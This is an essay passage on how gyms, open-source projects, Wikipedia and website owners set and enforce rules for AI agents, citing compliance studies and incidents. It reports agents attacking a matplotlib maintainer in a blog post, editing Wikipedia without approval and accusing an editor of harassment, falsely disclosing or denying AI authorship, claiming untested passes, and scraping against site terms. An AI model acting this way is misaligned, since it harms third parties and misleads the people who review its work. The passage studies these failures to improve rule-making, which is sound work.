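For small losses, the most practical step is to complain to the business whose system the agent used. The business can check its records, tell the person what happened and often fix the problem, whoever is legally responsible. The agent's user can make this much easier. Bird had the agent report the security flaw in an email, which he approved before it went out. He also had the removed member's ID number, which the gym could presumably have matched to a name, so he could have asked the gym to restore that person's place.

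In response to the case, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), a government cyber security agency, advised individuals to give agents only low-risk tasks and to review their actions, particularly when other people or outside services are involved. Almost any booking, including the dinner, involves one or the other, and few users will review every step. Users are more likely to follow a narrower rule that requires the agent to ask before it changes anything belonging to someone else.

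The agency also tells online services to test their software for weaknesses and check who is making each request. A gym that did so would not let a stranger cancel a member's booking. It could also email members whenever one of their bookings disappears, so they can object while staff can still restore it.

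## How communities set rules for agents that contribute to their spaces

A gym can change its booking software so that nobody can cancel a stranger's place. Open-source projects have a harder problem because they depend on strangers to propose changes. Anyone can send a project a pull request, which is a set of proposed changes with a short description. The maintainers, often volunteers, review it and decide whether to merge it into the official code. An agent that writes a pull request works for a user the maintainers have probably never met. The maintainers can't see the agent's settings, limit its tools or interrupt it. They can publish rules, but developers train their models to rank those rules, like other third-party text, below the user's request.

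Agents have made it much easier to write a plausible change, but reviewing one takes as much work as ever. Yang, He and Zhou (2026), in *A First Look at Coding Agents' Compliance with AI Contribution Rules*, put the number of AI-written pull requests on GitHub at close to a million. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a Python charting library with about 130 million downloads a month, describes a surge of low-quality contributions from coding agents that strains the maintainers' ability to keep up with reviews (quoted in Daring Fireball's *An OpenClaw AI Agent Wrote and Published a Hit Piece*, 2026). According to Manita and Amari (2026), in *Regulating the Machine Contributor*, the curl project, which maintains a data-transfer tool, stopped paying for reports of security flaws in February 2026 because it was receiving too many poor AI-generated reports to sort through.

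### What the rules say

Hora, Robbes and Zacchiroli (2026), in *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]*, searched the 2,000 most popular active repositories on GitHub for rules about contributors' use of AI. They found such rules in 245, or about one in eight, and added the policies of 36 other well-known projects and organisations. They then classified all 281 policies by hand:

| What the policy says | Share of policies |
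|---|---|
| Permits or encourages AI in code contributions | 83.3% |
| Forbids AI in code contributions | 14.9% |
| Requires close human involvement, such as reviewing, testing and explaining the work | 67.3% |
| Requires contributors to disclose their use of AI | 48.8% |
| Holds the human contributor accountable | 43.4% |
| Forbids AI in comments and discussions | 27.8% |
| Forbids AI in reports of bugs and security problems | 14.6% |

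Most projects therefore accept AI-written code if a person takes responsibility for it. LLVM, a set of tools for building compilers, requires contributors to read all such code before submitting it for review and to be able to answer questions about it. Manita and Amari consider this stricter than Article 14 of the EU AI Act, which doesn't require people to show that they understand a system's work. Many projects that welcome AI-written code still want people to write their own messages. The maintainers of the database project DuckDB, for example, may hide comments they believe an AI wrote.

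Projects disagree about how to disclose AI use. Apache Kafka accepts a "Co-Authored-By" line in the commit message. RustPython asks for "Assisted-by" and rejects "Co-authored-by", which coding agents often add by default. Requests, a popular Python library, tells contributors to remove any line that credits an AI as co-author and to take full ownership of the code. An agent that handles disclosure the same way in every project will break some projects' rules, and a contributor who works on several projects can easily do the same.

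These policies are very new. Of 92 files devoted entirely to AI policy, 84 date from 2026, and projects had already revised about half of all 92. The revisions with a clear explanation mostly tightened quality checks, clarified disclosure rules or required human accountability, while three restricted AI use further.

It is less clear whether projects are becoming more permissive overall. *AI Policy, Disclosure, and Human in the Loop* (Hora and Robbes, 2026) found that 78% of 118 policies allowed AI, compared with 83.3% in the later study. But the later study covered more projects and used different categories. The earlier study counted policies that "discourage" AI, including Mastodon's statement that it generally does not encourage AI-assisted contributions, while the later one counted policies that forbid it. These differences in method could explain the entire five-point gap.

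### Allowing AI but not unsupervised agents

Some projects accept AI-assisted work but refuse agents that act without supervision. Requests bans "unsupervised agentic tools like OpenClaw", and so does Starship, which makes a customisable command line. In its policy, llama.cpp, which makes software for running language models on ordinary computers, instructs fully autonomous agents to stop and to update their memory to exclude llama.cpp from future work. DSPy, a framework for building programs on language models, tells any agent reading its rules to have its user submit the contribution instead.

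Hora and colleagues counted only 26 explicit bans on autonomous agents, but the two-thirds of policies that require close human involvement also exclude these agents in effect, at least if read literally. By contrast, NetBox, a tool for documenting computer networks, removed its ban on AI-generated pull requests and added guidance for agents to its AGENTS.md file. Nobody appears to have studied whether the contributions it receives got better or worse afterwards.

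A policy written for people who use AI may not cover an agent that nobody supervises. Manita and Amari compared six organisations and found that only LLVM and matplotlib dealt with this case explicitly. SymPy, a Python algebra library, made contributors responsible for AI-assisted work, but its members realised in February 2026 that the rule depended on having a person to hold responsible. Manita proposed an amendment, which the project closed without adopting.

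### Testing whether agents follow the rules

Yang, He and Zhou built a benchmark, RepoComplianceBench, to test whether agents read and follow such rules. They started with 455 rules from 102 communities and kept four kinds. A ban prohibits the agent from contributing. A disclosure rule requires it to say that an AI did the work, and a verification rule requires it to run certain checks. A handoff rule reserves a step for a person, such as writing the fix or opening the pull request.

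The researchers chose 106 recently resolved issues, all simple defects, from 49 repositories. For each one, they rebuilt the project as it stood before the fix, leaving out the later history, which would have revealed the fix. They had an agent resolve the issue and write a pull request description. They sent nothing to the real projects, so they counted a finished change with a description as a submission. A language model judged whether the agent had followed the rule and had to cite evidence from the run. People audited a random sample of the model's decisions and found no errors.

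The test covered four agents: Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6, Codex with GPT-5.3-Codex, Codex with GPT-5.5, and OpenCode with DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Each worked under four conditions.

- Unaided: the agent received the project as any contributor's agent would.
- Reminder: the researchers added a sentence to AGENTS.md saying that AI-assisted contributions must comply with the project's AI policy.
- Quote: they added the exact text of the rule to AGENTS.md.
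- Feedback: when an unaided run broke the rule, they sent the agent one message that named the clause and asked it to correct its submission.

The table gives the lowest and highest compliance among the four agents. The feedback column also includes runs that complied unaided.

| Rule | Unaided | Reminder | Quote | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban | 0% | 0–3% | 0–10% | 0–23% |
| Disclosure | 17–40% | 14–60% | 20–77% | 55–97% |
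| Verification | 4–92% | 8–84% | 8–92% | 90–100% |
| Handoff | 0% | no estimate | no estimate | 0–33% |

Unaided agents opened the relevant policy file in only 12 of 347 runs, and 242 of the 248 violations happened in runs where the agent had not opened it. When agents did comply, they were mostly following their default behaviour. GPT-5.5 ran the required checks in 92% of unaided runs and GPT-5.3-Codex in 4%, but the agents read the rule in almost none of these runs.

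Quoting the rule made disclosure more common for every agent except DeepSeek. Feedback raised the disclosure rate to at least 81% for three of the four agents, but GPT-5.3-Codex reached only 55% because it often named the wrong company. Both GPT-5.3-Codex and DeepSeek sometimes signed their work as Claude, and other runs ticked a box stating that no AI had taken part. A maintainer who checked only that the box or disclosure line was there would have accepted all of these false statements.

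A reminder or a quotation barely raised compliance with verification rules, but one feedback message brought every agent to at least 90%. The paper concludes that placing a rule where the agent reads it, a reminder, or feedback will raise compliance with both kinds of rule. Its results support this for disclosure, but for verification only feedback worked.

Unaided agents never obeyed a ban or a handoff rule. Quoting the ban led GPT-5.5 to refuse in 3 of 30 runs and had no effect on the other agents. After feedback, Claude Sonnet 4.6 withdrew its contribution in 7 of 30 runs and GPT-5.5 in none. Only DeepSeek responded to feedback on a handoff rule, in 3 of 9 runs. The abstract's statement that agents never refuse under any condition is therefore slightly too strong.

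The samples are small, so an agent that obeys a ban in 0 of 30 runs could still have a true compliance rate as high as 11.6%. Even at that rate, it would ignore about nine bans in ten. Handoff was usually tested in 9 runs, and the limit for 0 of 9 is 33.6%. Newer agents may do better. The study also measures what agents prepare, and a real user might read the finished change and decide not to send it.

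### Why agents add steps but rarely stop

Bans and handoff rules are both restraint rules. Yang and colleagues suggest that agents follow instructions that add to their work but resist those that undo it. An agent can run the tests or add a line of disclosure and still keep its fix, but withdrawing means discarding it. They suspect that training rewards agents for finishing tasks and never for stopping, so concluding "I should not contribute here" counts as a failure. This explanation is plausible, but they haven't tested it.

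They also argue that stronger models are more stubborn, because GPT-5.5 never withdrew. The evidence is thin, since GPT-5.3-Codex, the weaker model in the same harness, withdrew only twice in 30 runs, a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-5.5 was also the only agent to refuse any work when AGENTS.md contained the ban from the start. It may matter whether the agent learns of the ban before or after doing the work, although three refusals are too few to settle this.

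The wording of the feedback may also have contributed. The paper describes the message in one place as asking the agent to fix its submission and in another as asking it to withdraw. An agent asked to fix its submission might well try to improve it rather than withdraw.

Agents can hold back in other settings. In Chen's experiments on compaction, no model broke a restraint rule while the full history was in view. Those rules limited what the agent did for the people it worked for. In RepoComplianceBench, the user wanted a fix and the community didn't want one from an AI, so the agent couldn't satisfy both. The low figures may reflect agents putting users ahead of communities as much as any general difficulty with stopping. An experiment could test this by having the user say, "Follow the project's rules, even if that means you can't do this."

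Users can add that sentence themselves, though its effect is unknown. They can also read the project's policy before starting the agent, which takes a few minutes and doesn't depend on the agent.

### The agent that attacked a maintainer

On 11 February 2026 Scott Shambaugh closed a matplotlib pull request from crabby-rathbun, an OpenClaw agent's GitHub account. Willison (2026) reports that the agent had proposed a minor speed improvement in response to an issue labelled "Good first issue". Projects use that label for easy tasks that help newcomers get started. Matplotlib requires that a person understand any new code, so Shambaugh treated the closure as routine.

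The agent replied on GitHub with a link to a blog post it had published about Shambaugh. "Judge the code, not the coder," it wrote. "Your prejudice is hurting matplotlib." In the post, which was about 1,100 words long, the agent accused Shambaugh by name of insecurity and gatekeeping and made obvious factual errors. Shambaugh later plotted the agent's GitHub activity and found that it had worked at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours. It published the attack eight hours into that period. The agent later posted an apology but left the attack online.

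The agent's owner eventually sent Shambaugh an anonymous statement. Shambaugh's own account, The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, reproduces it. The owner had set the agent to find and fix bugs in scientific software as a "social experiment", with very little supervision. When it reported a comment on one of its pull requests, the owner usually answered with something like "you respond, dont ask me". After the agent reported the bad reaction to its attack, the owner told it to act more professionally, but kept it running for six days after the post appeared.

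The owner also shared the file that defined the agent's personality. It described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and included instructions to have strong opinions, not to back down when it was right, to champion free speech, and not to be an asshole. The file contained no instruction to carry out an attack. The agent could edit the file, so the owner may not have written all of it.

Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent wrote and published the post without instruction or approval, a 20% chance that its owner directed or approved the post, and a 5% chance that a person was pretending to be an agent. The post attacked Shambaugh himself, and his estimates rest partly on a statement nobody can verify. He argues that the harm to the target is the same in each case.

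The owner took the precaution of running the agent in a sandbox with its own accounts. This protected the owner's personal data but not Shambaugh, who had never used the agent. Requiring the owner's approval before each blog post would have given them a chance to stop the attack.

Matplotlib's policy kept the code out and gave Shambaugh a clear reason to close the pull request without a long review. But the project had no power over the agent's blog. Under its rules, it could ban the account and report it to GitHub, but it could not identify the owner or stop them from opening another. The Shamblog reports that the agent went on submitting code to other projects. It became inactive on GitHub only after Shambaugh asked the owner to shut it down.

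### Wikipedia

Wikipedia has had automated contributors since 2002. Its bots fix common spelling mistakes, notify editors of errors and have created articles. Owners must get approval before switching a bot on, so the community can ask them about it before it edits anything.

In early March 2026, an account called TomWikiAssist began writing and editing Wikipedia articles without approval as a bot. The Wikipedian's *TomWikiAssist* reports that volunteers recognised one of its articles as AI-written. When they asked, the account said it was an agent built with Claude and OpenClaw. IBTimes UK's *Wikipedia Bans AI Agent for Spamming Articles* adds that the account admitted it had not applied for approval. An administrator blocked it for editing autonomously without permission.

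One editor had also posted a string of characters meant to trigger a safety feature in Claude models and make the agent stop. It worked at first, but when another editor tried it several days later, the agent kept going and wrote a complaint accusing that editor of harassment. The editor then found evidence that the agent's owner had changed its code between the two attempts. The string depended on software the owner controlled, but Wikipedia enforced the block on its own servers, so the agent couldn't edit articles no matter how its owner changed it. The agent could still write on its own talk page until administrators removed that right too. It then complained on its blog.

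The owner called the ban an "overreaction", according to Gizmodo, which says his own account undermines the idea that the agent did everything by itself. He had thought Wikipedia lacked some important articles and that his agent could write them decently. Some of its work was competent enough to pass a casual review, but volunteers still had to check it, which they had never agreed to do.

Later that month, English Wikipedia banned the use of language models to generate or rewrite article text, except for copyediting one's own writing and for translation. Its earlier rule had covered only new articles written from scratch. Reporters' Lab's *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content* quotes Ilyas Lebleu, the editor who proposed the change: "An AI agent can just run wild 24 hours per day."

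There is no good measure yet of what these rules have achieved. Editors reported a second suspected agent on 19 March. It had ignored warnings and used home internet connections to mask its origin, and they blocked it too. Both cases show that a block works once someone notices the agent, but not how many agents edit at a human pace, never disclose what they are and escape notice. Editors also disagreed over whether the old rules on "bot-like editing", which grew out of worries about speed and volume, cover such agents.

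### The case for and against bans

The best argument for a ban is that it saves maintainers' time. The photo-storage project Immich asks people not to submit pull requests generated by a language model because, in its experience, such code needs a lot of back-and-forth. Under a ban, maintainers can close these submissions without first finding a fault in each one. Bans can also protect things other than code quality. Mastodon, the social network, wants to preserve genuine human interaction, and LLVM keeps AI away from its "good first issues", which people couldn't learn from if agents took them all.

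The main argument against bans is that maintainers often can't tell who used AI, so a ban mostly affects people who admit it and gives everyone else a reason to hide it. Deno, which makes software for running JavaScript, instead requires disclosure, promises no penalty for using AI, and rejects pull requests when it suspects undisclosed use. Honest contributors therefore have less to fear, although Deno can still reject someone's work on a mistaken suspicion.

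A ban also turns away useful help. Hora and colleagues cite estimates that close to 30% of projects on GitHub, and 76% of new ones, had adopted coding agents by early 2026. Many capable contributors may therefore use agents routinely, and some may need AI to write in a second language. ClickHouse, a database project, treats AI as a normal tool, like a keyboard, and doesn't ask contributors whether they used it. The agent that complained that matplotlib should judge the code was also partly right, since a correct fix works the same whoever wrote it. But someone has to check that the fix is correct and deal with it if it later breaks, and when an agent is unsupervised, there is no person behind it to share that work.

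For most projects, requiring a person to understand and take responsibility for each contribution seems better than banning AI. This requirement addresses the burden that maintainers complain about and leaves careful contributors free to choose their tools. A ban makes more sense for a project that can manage with fewer contributions or that values human authorship for its own sake. No study has yet compared projects before and after adopting either kind of rule, so this judgment is based on the reasons for the rules rather than their results.

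### Making rules work

A disclosure rule should be in a file that agents load automatically, and it should give the exact wording the project wants. Agents often miss rules that appear only in the contribution guide or pull request form. Yang, He and Zhou give llama.cpp as an example. Its AGENTS.md contains the ban and handoff rules, but its disclosure and verification rules are in places an agent may never look. Their results suggest that the project would gain more from moving the disclosure rule into AGENTS.md than from moving the verification rule. Harness makers could prevent false signatures by having the harness add the model's name instead of leaving this to the agent.

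To verify contributions, a project can have a bot reply to a pull request and name the missing check. Running the tests on the project's own servers is safer, because agents sometimes report that all tests passed without having run them.

A written ban on agents, like a website's robots.txt file, depends on voluntary compliance. Projects that want the ban to hold should enforce it outside the agent, by closing the submission or blocking the merge until a person has reviewed the change. Hora and colleagues found 91 policies that threaten to close poor AI-generated pull requests with little or no review, and 39 that threaten to ban or block the sender. An automatic check can close pull requests that carry an AI label, but it will miss AI-generated ones submitted without it.

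Rules that apply to everyone don't require anyone to detect AI. Docusaurus, a tool for building documentation sites, requires the team's approval before anyone submits a significant change. Kilo Code, an open-source coding agent, asks contributors to have no more than three pull requests open at a time. The testing tool Vitest labels a submission "maybe automated" if it seems to have no human behind it, then closes it after three days unless a real person responds. An agent could still pose as that person, but the maintainers spend very little time on a submission whose owner has stopped checking on it.

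Such limits also affect newcomers who have done nothing wrong. PocketBase, a small database server project, went furthest by temporarily letting only existing collaborators open pull requests. The Ghostty terminal project keeps a public list of people who submit bad AI-generated work. Other projects may use the list too, so a mistaken entry could affect someone across several projects. Projects that use such a list should let people appeal.

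Maintainers can test their rules before relying on them. They can copy the repository, give two or three common agents an issue the project has already resolved, and see whether the agents disclose their work accurately and run the required checks. After a rule takes effect, the project should compare its review hours and the number of submissions it closes with the figures from the months before. It should also count how many first-time contributors come back, because a rule that saves reviewers' time by driving newcomers away may leave the project with fewer maintainers later.

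## How website owners set rules for visiting agents

Open-source maintainers see a pull request before they merge it, but the owner of a restaurant's website may learn of an agent's visit only from the server log, which may not identify the visitor as an agent. Since 1994, website owners have been able to give automated visitors instructions in a text file called robots.txt, but its designers had search engines in mind.

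### How robots.txt works

An owner puts the file at the top of the site, at an address such as example.com/robots.txt, and lists which automated visitors should stay out of which pages. This version closes a restaurant's whole site to GPTBot, one of OpenAI's crawlers, and closes only the booking pages to everyone else:

```
User-agent: GPTBot
Disallow: /

User-agent: *
Disallow: /booking/
```

A crawler is a program that visits many web pages to build a search index or collect text for training AI models. It is expected to read a site's robots.txt file first and skip any pages the file closes to it. Nothing forces a crawler to do this, but the large search engines have mostly complied because the arrangement gave them pages to index and brought site owners visitors.

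An agent that fetches one page for one person fits this arrangement badly. *Fetch, Read, Reuse* (Chen, Canini and colleagues, 2026) points out that such an agent combines the roles of several older kinds of software. It requests a page because somebody wants it now, as a browser does, but it then passes the page to a model, which may receive only part of it. The company behind the agent may also keep a copy and use it to answer other people's questions. The robots.txt standard covers crawlers and doesn't mention fetches that a user starts, so each company decides whether to follow it for those fetches.

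AI companies differ on whether robots.txt applies when a user starts a fetch. OpenAI says the rules "may not apply" to these fetches because a person starts them. Anthropic says its bots respect robots.txt and makes no exception for them. xAI's documentation doesn't address the question.

Both positions are defensible. A restaurant that uses robots.txt to close its booking pages may only want to keep them out of search results, and may be glad when a customer's agent looks for a table. But the owner can make that exception only by naming each company's fetcher in the file. The owner also can't use robots.txt to let an agent check which tables are available but stop it from booking one.

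### Which agents read the file

Chen and colleagues ran two websites of their own between September and November 2026. They put a unique code on each test page, asked AI services questions about the pages, and recorded every request that reached their servers. The codes showed whether an answer came from a new visit or a stored copy. The main tests covered the services that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI sell to programmers:

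| | OpenAI | Anthropic | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name the fetcher gives | ChatGPT-User | Claude-User | An ordinary Mac browser |
| Requests per question (median) | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| Requests for robots.txt | None | In the hour before 99.9% of page requests | None traceable to xAI |
| Delay before answers reflect a changed page | About 30 minutes | A day or more | A day or more |

The researchers conclude that OpenAI and xAI do not honour robots.txt. However, their test sites allowed every visitor, so they never tested whether a fetcher would obey a ban. The conclusion is still reasonable for OpenAI, because a fetcher that never reads the file can't follow it unless the company obtains the rules some other way. It is weaker for xAI, because the researchers recognised its requests by a tag in each page's address. A request for robots.txt would not carry that tag, so they could have missed it.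 The results show that Anthropic's fetcher reads the rules, but not that it would obey a ban.

A website owner can write a rule for ChatGPT-User or block it. The owner can't easily single out xAI's requests, because they look like ordinary browser visits and came from more than a thousand networks.

Owners had little success with other signals either. A busy server can send a "Retry-After" message with the number of seconds to wait, but none of the three services waited and then tried again. All three also reused pages fetched for one customer to answer another, and mostly ignored the standard instructions on how long to keep a copy. In mid-October, Anthropic began to respect the strictest of these instructions on the test sites, though not consistently elsewhere. If a restaurant's lift breaks and the owner removes "step-free access" from its page, an agent working from an old copy may go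 on recommending the place to wheelchair users for a day.

These results cover services that search and read, at one point in time. They don't show how an agent behaves when it clicks buttons or logs in, and the companies may treat established websites differently from two new ones.

### Reading the rules and scraping anyway

Many owners also restrict automated visitors in their terms of service, the legal conditions for using a site. In *SCRAPEBENCH*, Imperial, Slate and Kolt (2026) tested whether agents comply with either kind of rule. They examined 1,895 of the world's most visited websites, all mainly in English. Of these, 1,626 prohibited scraping, the automated collection of a site's content, and 269 did not explicitly prohibit it.

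The researchers gave each agent a tool for fetching pages, which it could use up to five times, and asked it to scrape a site's landing page. If the site prohibited scraping, they counted a violation when the agent fetched any page other than robots.txt or the terms. They repeated the test with eight versions of the request, from the bare instruction to a legal warning with the full rules attached.

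With the bare instruction, five of the six agents almost never complied, and Grok 4.20 complied at 11% of the sites. The table gives the share of prohibited sites at which each agent complied under three other versions:

| Agent's model | Links to the rules | Full text and a legal warning | Instruction to ignore the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 41.5% | 85.9% | 99.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 16.6% | 85.7% | 41.6% |
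| GPT-5.2 | 14.2% | 60.6% | 11.7% |
| Grok 4.20 | 7.9% | 59.7% | 0.6% |
| Qwen3 Max | 7.6% | 13.8% | 1.7% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 4.7% | 62.7% | 9.5% |

When the instruction included the phrase "ignore the terms", Claude refused at 99.7% of the sites that had a prohibition and 98.5% of the sites that had none. The phrase probably triggered a general refusal, so the 99.7% doesn't show that Claude read the rules and followed them.

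GPT-5.2 is the clearest case of an agent that read the rules but did not follow them. When it had links, it opened robots.txt in 100% of cases and the terms of service in 82.8%, yet it complied in only 14.2%. Across all six agents, 535 of the 1,260 violations examined included a stated reason. In 69.7% of these 535, the agent had found no ban in robots.txt and went ahead without regard to the terms. In another 18.5%, it had misread the terms as permission.

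The first mistake is easy to make, because 1,024 of the 1,626 sites prohibited scraping only in their terms. An agent that opened robots.txt there was right that it contained no ban, but wrong to treat this as permission. (Stated reasons can mislead, and more than half of the violations came with none.)

The same rules worked much better when the user pasted them into the request, so misreading can't explain everything. GPT-5.2's compliance rose to 73.9% even when the user pasted the rules without any instruction to obey them. Fetched pages may carry no authority, whereas rules in the user's own message suggest that the user cares about them. Timing may matter too, since the agent sees pasted rules before it fetches anything. Imperial and colleagues did not test these explanations separately. Complying also meant giving up the task, which agents rarely did for open-source projects either.

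The researchers also asked 180 people to decide whether to press a button that would scrape various sites. With the bare instruction, people held back at 48.9% of the sites with a prohibition and 38.9% of those without one. They were far more cautious than most of the agents, but not much better at telling the two kinds of site apart. Participants who read the terms complied more often (67.1%) than those who did not (55.7%).

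"Compliance" here means following the owner's stated rules, and violating them is not necessarily illegal. A user who wants a restaurant's opening hours might not think of one page view as scraping. The researchers also counted a robots.txt file as a prohibition if it named an AI crawler, though the owner might object only to that crawler. This affects few results, since only 101 sites relied on robots.txt alone.

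Imperial and colleagues suggest that developers could put the rules and a warning in the system prompt, so that users wouldn't have to paste in legal texts. A simpler solution for robots.txt is to have the fetching tool check the file and block disallowed pages, even if the agent requests them. The tool in the experiment fetched anything the agent requested. Terms of service are harder to check automatically because owners write them in legal prose.

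### Two proposed replacements

Marro, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Permission Manifests for Web Agents*, propose a file called agent-permissions.json, in which owners say what agents may do on a page. With a rule like this, a restaurant could let an agent press its booking button only after a person has confirmed:

```
{ "verb": "click_element",
  "selector": "#book-table",
  "allowed": true,
  "modifiers": { "human_in_the_loop": true } }
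```

The owner can also limit how often an agent may click, or direct it to an API, which is usually more reliable than clicking. The harness, the software that controls the agent's browser, can enforce rules about particular buttons and links because these rules are precise. Before each click, it checks the owner's file and blocks the click if a rule forbids it. Broader rules, such as a ban on sending unsolicited messages, go to the model as text. The model might not follow them, and a malicious owner could use them for prompt injection.

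This system depends on companies voluntarily building the check into their agents and leaving it switched on. Marro and colleagues expect companies to do this because agents that follow the rules would be blocked less often. They also acknowledge that the file suits shops and booking services better than sites that rely on advertising, which can lose money even when an agent follows every rule.

In *Towards an Agent-First Web*, Bandara, Gore and colleagues (2026) propose agents.txt, in which the rules depend on who is visiting and why. Part of one might read:

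```
[personal-agent]
allow: true
rate-limit: 100000 tokens/day

[training-crawler]
allow: conditional
license-required: true
```

With every request, an agent would state its name, the kind of user it represents and its purpose, and the server would apply the matching rule. An agent could also carry a token showing that its user has a subscription, so the user wouldn't have to pay twice. Bandara and colleagues say enforcement by the server makes agents.txt more than an honour system.

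The server can enforce a limit on visitors who describe themselves honestly, but a company collecting training data could claim to be a personal agent. The proposal includes a cryptographic signature that could prove which company sent the request, but not what the company will do with the page. A server could still detect that a supposed personal agent had requested a million pages.

Neither format seems to be in use. Marro and colleagues have built a Python library that reads their file and a tool that generates it, but they name no website or agent product that uses it. agents.txt appears to be only a design so far. Signed requests are further along. Cloudflare has a system for them, and a draft internet standard dates from September 2026. Signed requests would help with either format, because an owner could reward agents that identify themselves and follow the rules.

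### Blocking agents

Owners who don't want to rely on goodwill can set their servers to refuse requests. Cloudflare, which handles more than 16% of internet traffic, moved in July 2025 to block AI crawlers unless the owner permits them. Since July 2026, its default settings for domains new to its network have also blocked bots it classifies as agents from pages that carry advertising.

Bandara and colleagues cite Cloudflare figures from mid-2025 showing that Google's search crawler fetched about 14 pages for every visitor it sent back to a website, while OpenAI's crawler fetched 1,700 and Anthropic's 73,000. These figures cover crawlers, which fetch pages in bulk, not agents acting for one person. A website owner who can't tell the two apart may block both.

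Agents that identify themselves can get less access to websites than agents that don't. *Get In, Decide, Prove* (de Valois-Franklin, Bogdan and colleagues, 2026) tested the websites of 555 merchants with two automated programs that openly identified themselves. Neither program could read the home page at 105 of the sites (18.9%), including 43% of the 35 travel sites. Three of the four merchants studied in more depth refused both programs at the pages where they sold things. An AI assistant working in a person's ordinary browser, with the person approving each step, could open pages at those three.

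The two programs were unknown and unsigned, and the sites might have blocked any automated visitor, so 18.9% isn't the share of shops that would block ChatGPT. Large brands are overrepresented in the sample, and the researchers' company has a commercial interest in assessing merchants. But the comparison shows why a developer might prefer not to have an agent identify itself.

### Amazon and Perplexity

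That choice became the subject of a lawsuit over Perplexity's Comet browser, whose agent can log in to a user's Amazon account and place orders. According to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), Amazon told Perplexity before Comet's release that it did not authorise such agents in its store. Perplexity declined to label the agent's requests with a name that Amazon could use to recognise and block them.

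Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, and a similar California law. It accused Perplexity of covertly entering customers' private accounts and creating security risks. Perplexity replied that Amazon wanted to stop agents because they "don't have eyeballs" for its advertising, according to The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools*.

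On 9 March 2026 a federal judge found "strong evidence" that Perplexity had broken both laws. She barred its agents from Amazon's systems while the case continued and ordered it to destroy the data they had obtained, according to Mondaq. The appeals court suspended the order, then cancelled it on 4 August. According to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), the judges held that when someone sends Perplexity's agent to Amazon, it is "the user who 'accessed' Amazon's computers", not Perplexity.

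The court treated the agent as the user's tool, even though Perplexity's servers do much of the work. According to a passage of the opinion in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *9th circuit reverses injunction* (2026), the agent takes screenshots on the user's computer, sends them to Perplexity, and receives instructions on where to go next.

Amazon asked the court to reconsider its August ruling, but on 10 September the court left it in place, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). The case isn't over. The August ruling concerned only whether Amazon was likely enough to win to justify a temporary ban, and it returned the dispute to the lower court.

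This was the first federal appeals decision on whether agents acting for users may enter online platforms, so it will probably influence other cases. It gives companies that make agents some protection from US hacking law. It does not oblige a website to let agents in, and Amazon can still try to detect and block them. The appeal also did not settle whether a customer who sends an agent breaks a contract with the shop. If the user is the one who accesses the site, owners may aim some future complaints at users.

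### The owner's terms and the user's choice of software

Website owners have good reasons to set terms for agents. They pay for the servers, and many fund their content with advertising that agents don't look at. A shop also has to deal with the consequences when an agent orders the wrong thing or a stranger tricks the agent into misusing an account. Customers agreed to conditions when they opened their accounts, and the owner can't apply those conditions if an agent hides what it is.

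Users have an interest in choosing the software that acts for them. They already choose their own browsers, and someone with a disability may find an agent easier to use than a cluttered page. A shop that can exclude all outside agents can block those that would compare its prices with a competitor's. The appeals court gave weight to this interest, writing that the ban "would impair consumer choice", as quoted in MediaPost's *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban* (2026). The American Civil Liberties Union and the Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech group at Columbia University, had urged the court to reject Amazon's broad reading of the laws.

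Bandara and colleagues would give an agent exactly the same access as the person it represents, except when it collects training data or works for a service that uses content for many people at once. The second exception matters because Chen and colleagues found OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI reusing pages fetched for one customer to answer others. OpenAI argues that a person started the fetch, but that argument applies better to the first answer than to later answers that reuse the page.

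Owners seem to have the stronger claim when they set rules about what an agent does to their site and to other people. They can reasonably ask it to identify itself, limit how often it visits, and require a person's confirmation before a booking. Their claim is weaker when they object only to a customer using different software for something the customer could do by hand. But reasonable conditions depend on agents identifying themselves honestly, and the companies behind them have little reason to allow this while many sites refuse any agent that does. One side would have to change its practice first, and neither the published standards nor the August ruling gives either side much reason to do so.

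### Setting a rule and checking it

An owner who prohibits scraping in the terms of service should repeat the ban in robots.txt, since agents often check that file and look no further. ScrapeBench doesn't report whether repeating the ban raises compliance, but doing so takes little effort. Owners who want different rules for crawlers and personal agents can list ChatGPT-User and Claude-User separately from OpenAI's and Anthropic's crawlers.

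Website owners need to enforce any rule that must hold on the server. For example, a restaurant can limit the number of bookings from one account and release any table that the customer doesn't confirm by email. This works whether the visitor is a person, an agent that identifies itself or one that doesn't.

To test a ban, an owner can use a version of Chen and colleagues' method. The owner creates two new pages, each with a different made-up code, and closes one in robots.txt. A day later, the owner gives several AI services both addresses and asks for the code on each page. If a service returns the code from the open page but not from the closed one, the ban probably worked. If it returns both, it ignored the ban, and the server's log should show the name it gave. A service that returns neither may have failed for some other reason, such as a block by the site's network provider.

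## Changing the developer's defaults through feedback and public consultation

The owner of a restaurant's website can require confirmation before an agent books a table there, but can't control how agents behave elsewhere. The developer can, because it sets their default behaviour. Users influence these defaults through ratings, complaints, and the record of which work they accept or reject. Developers also sometimes ask a sample of the public what the defaults should be. The developer decides how to act on both kinds of feedback.

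### How feedback enters training

In the simplest case, a chatbot's user rates a reply with a thumbs up or a thumbs down. The developer collects many of these ratings and uses them to train a reward model, a program that predicts how people would rate a reply. The developer then has the chatbot answer new questions, scores the answers with the reward model, and adjusts the chatbot to make high-scoring answers more likely. A thumbs down can therefore slightly change how a later version behaves for everyone, but it doesn't affect the conversation it came from.

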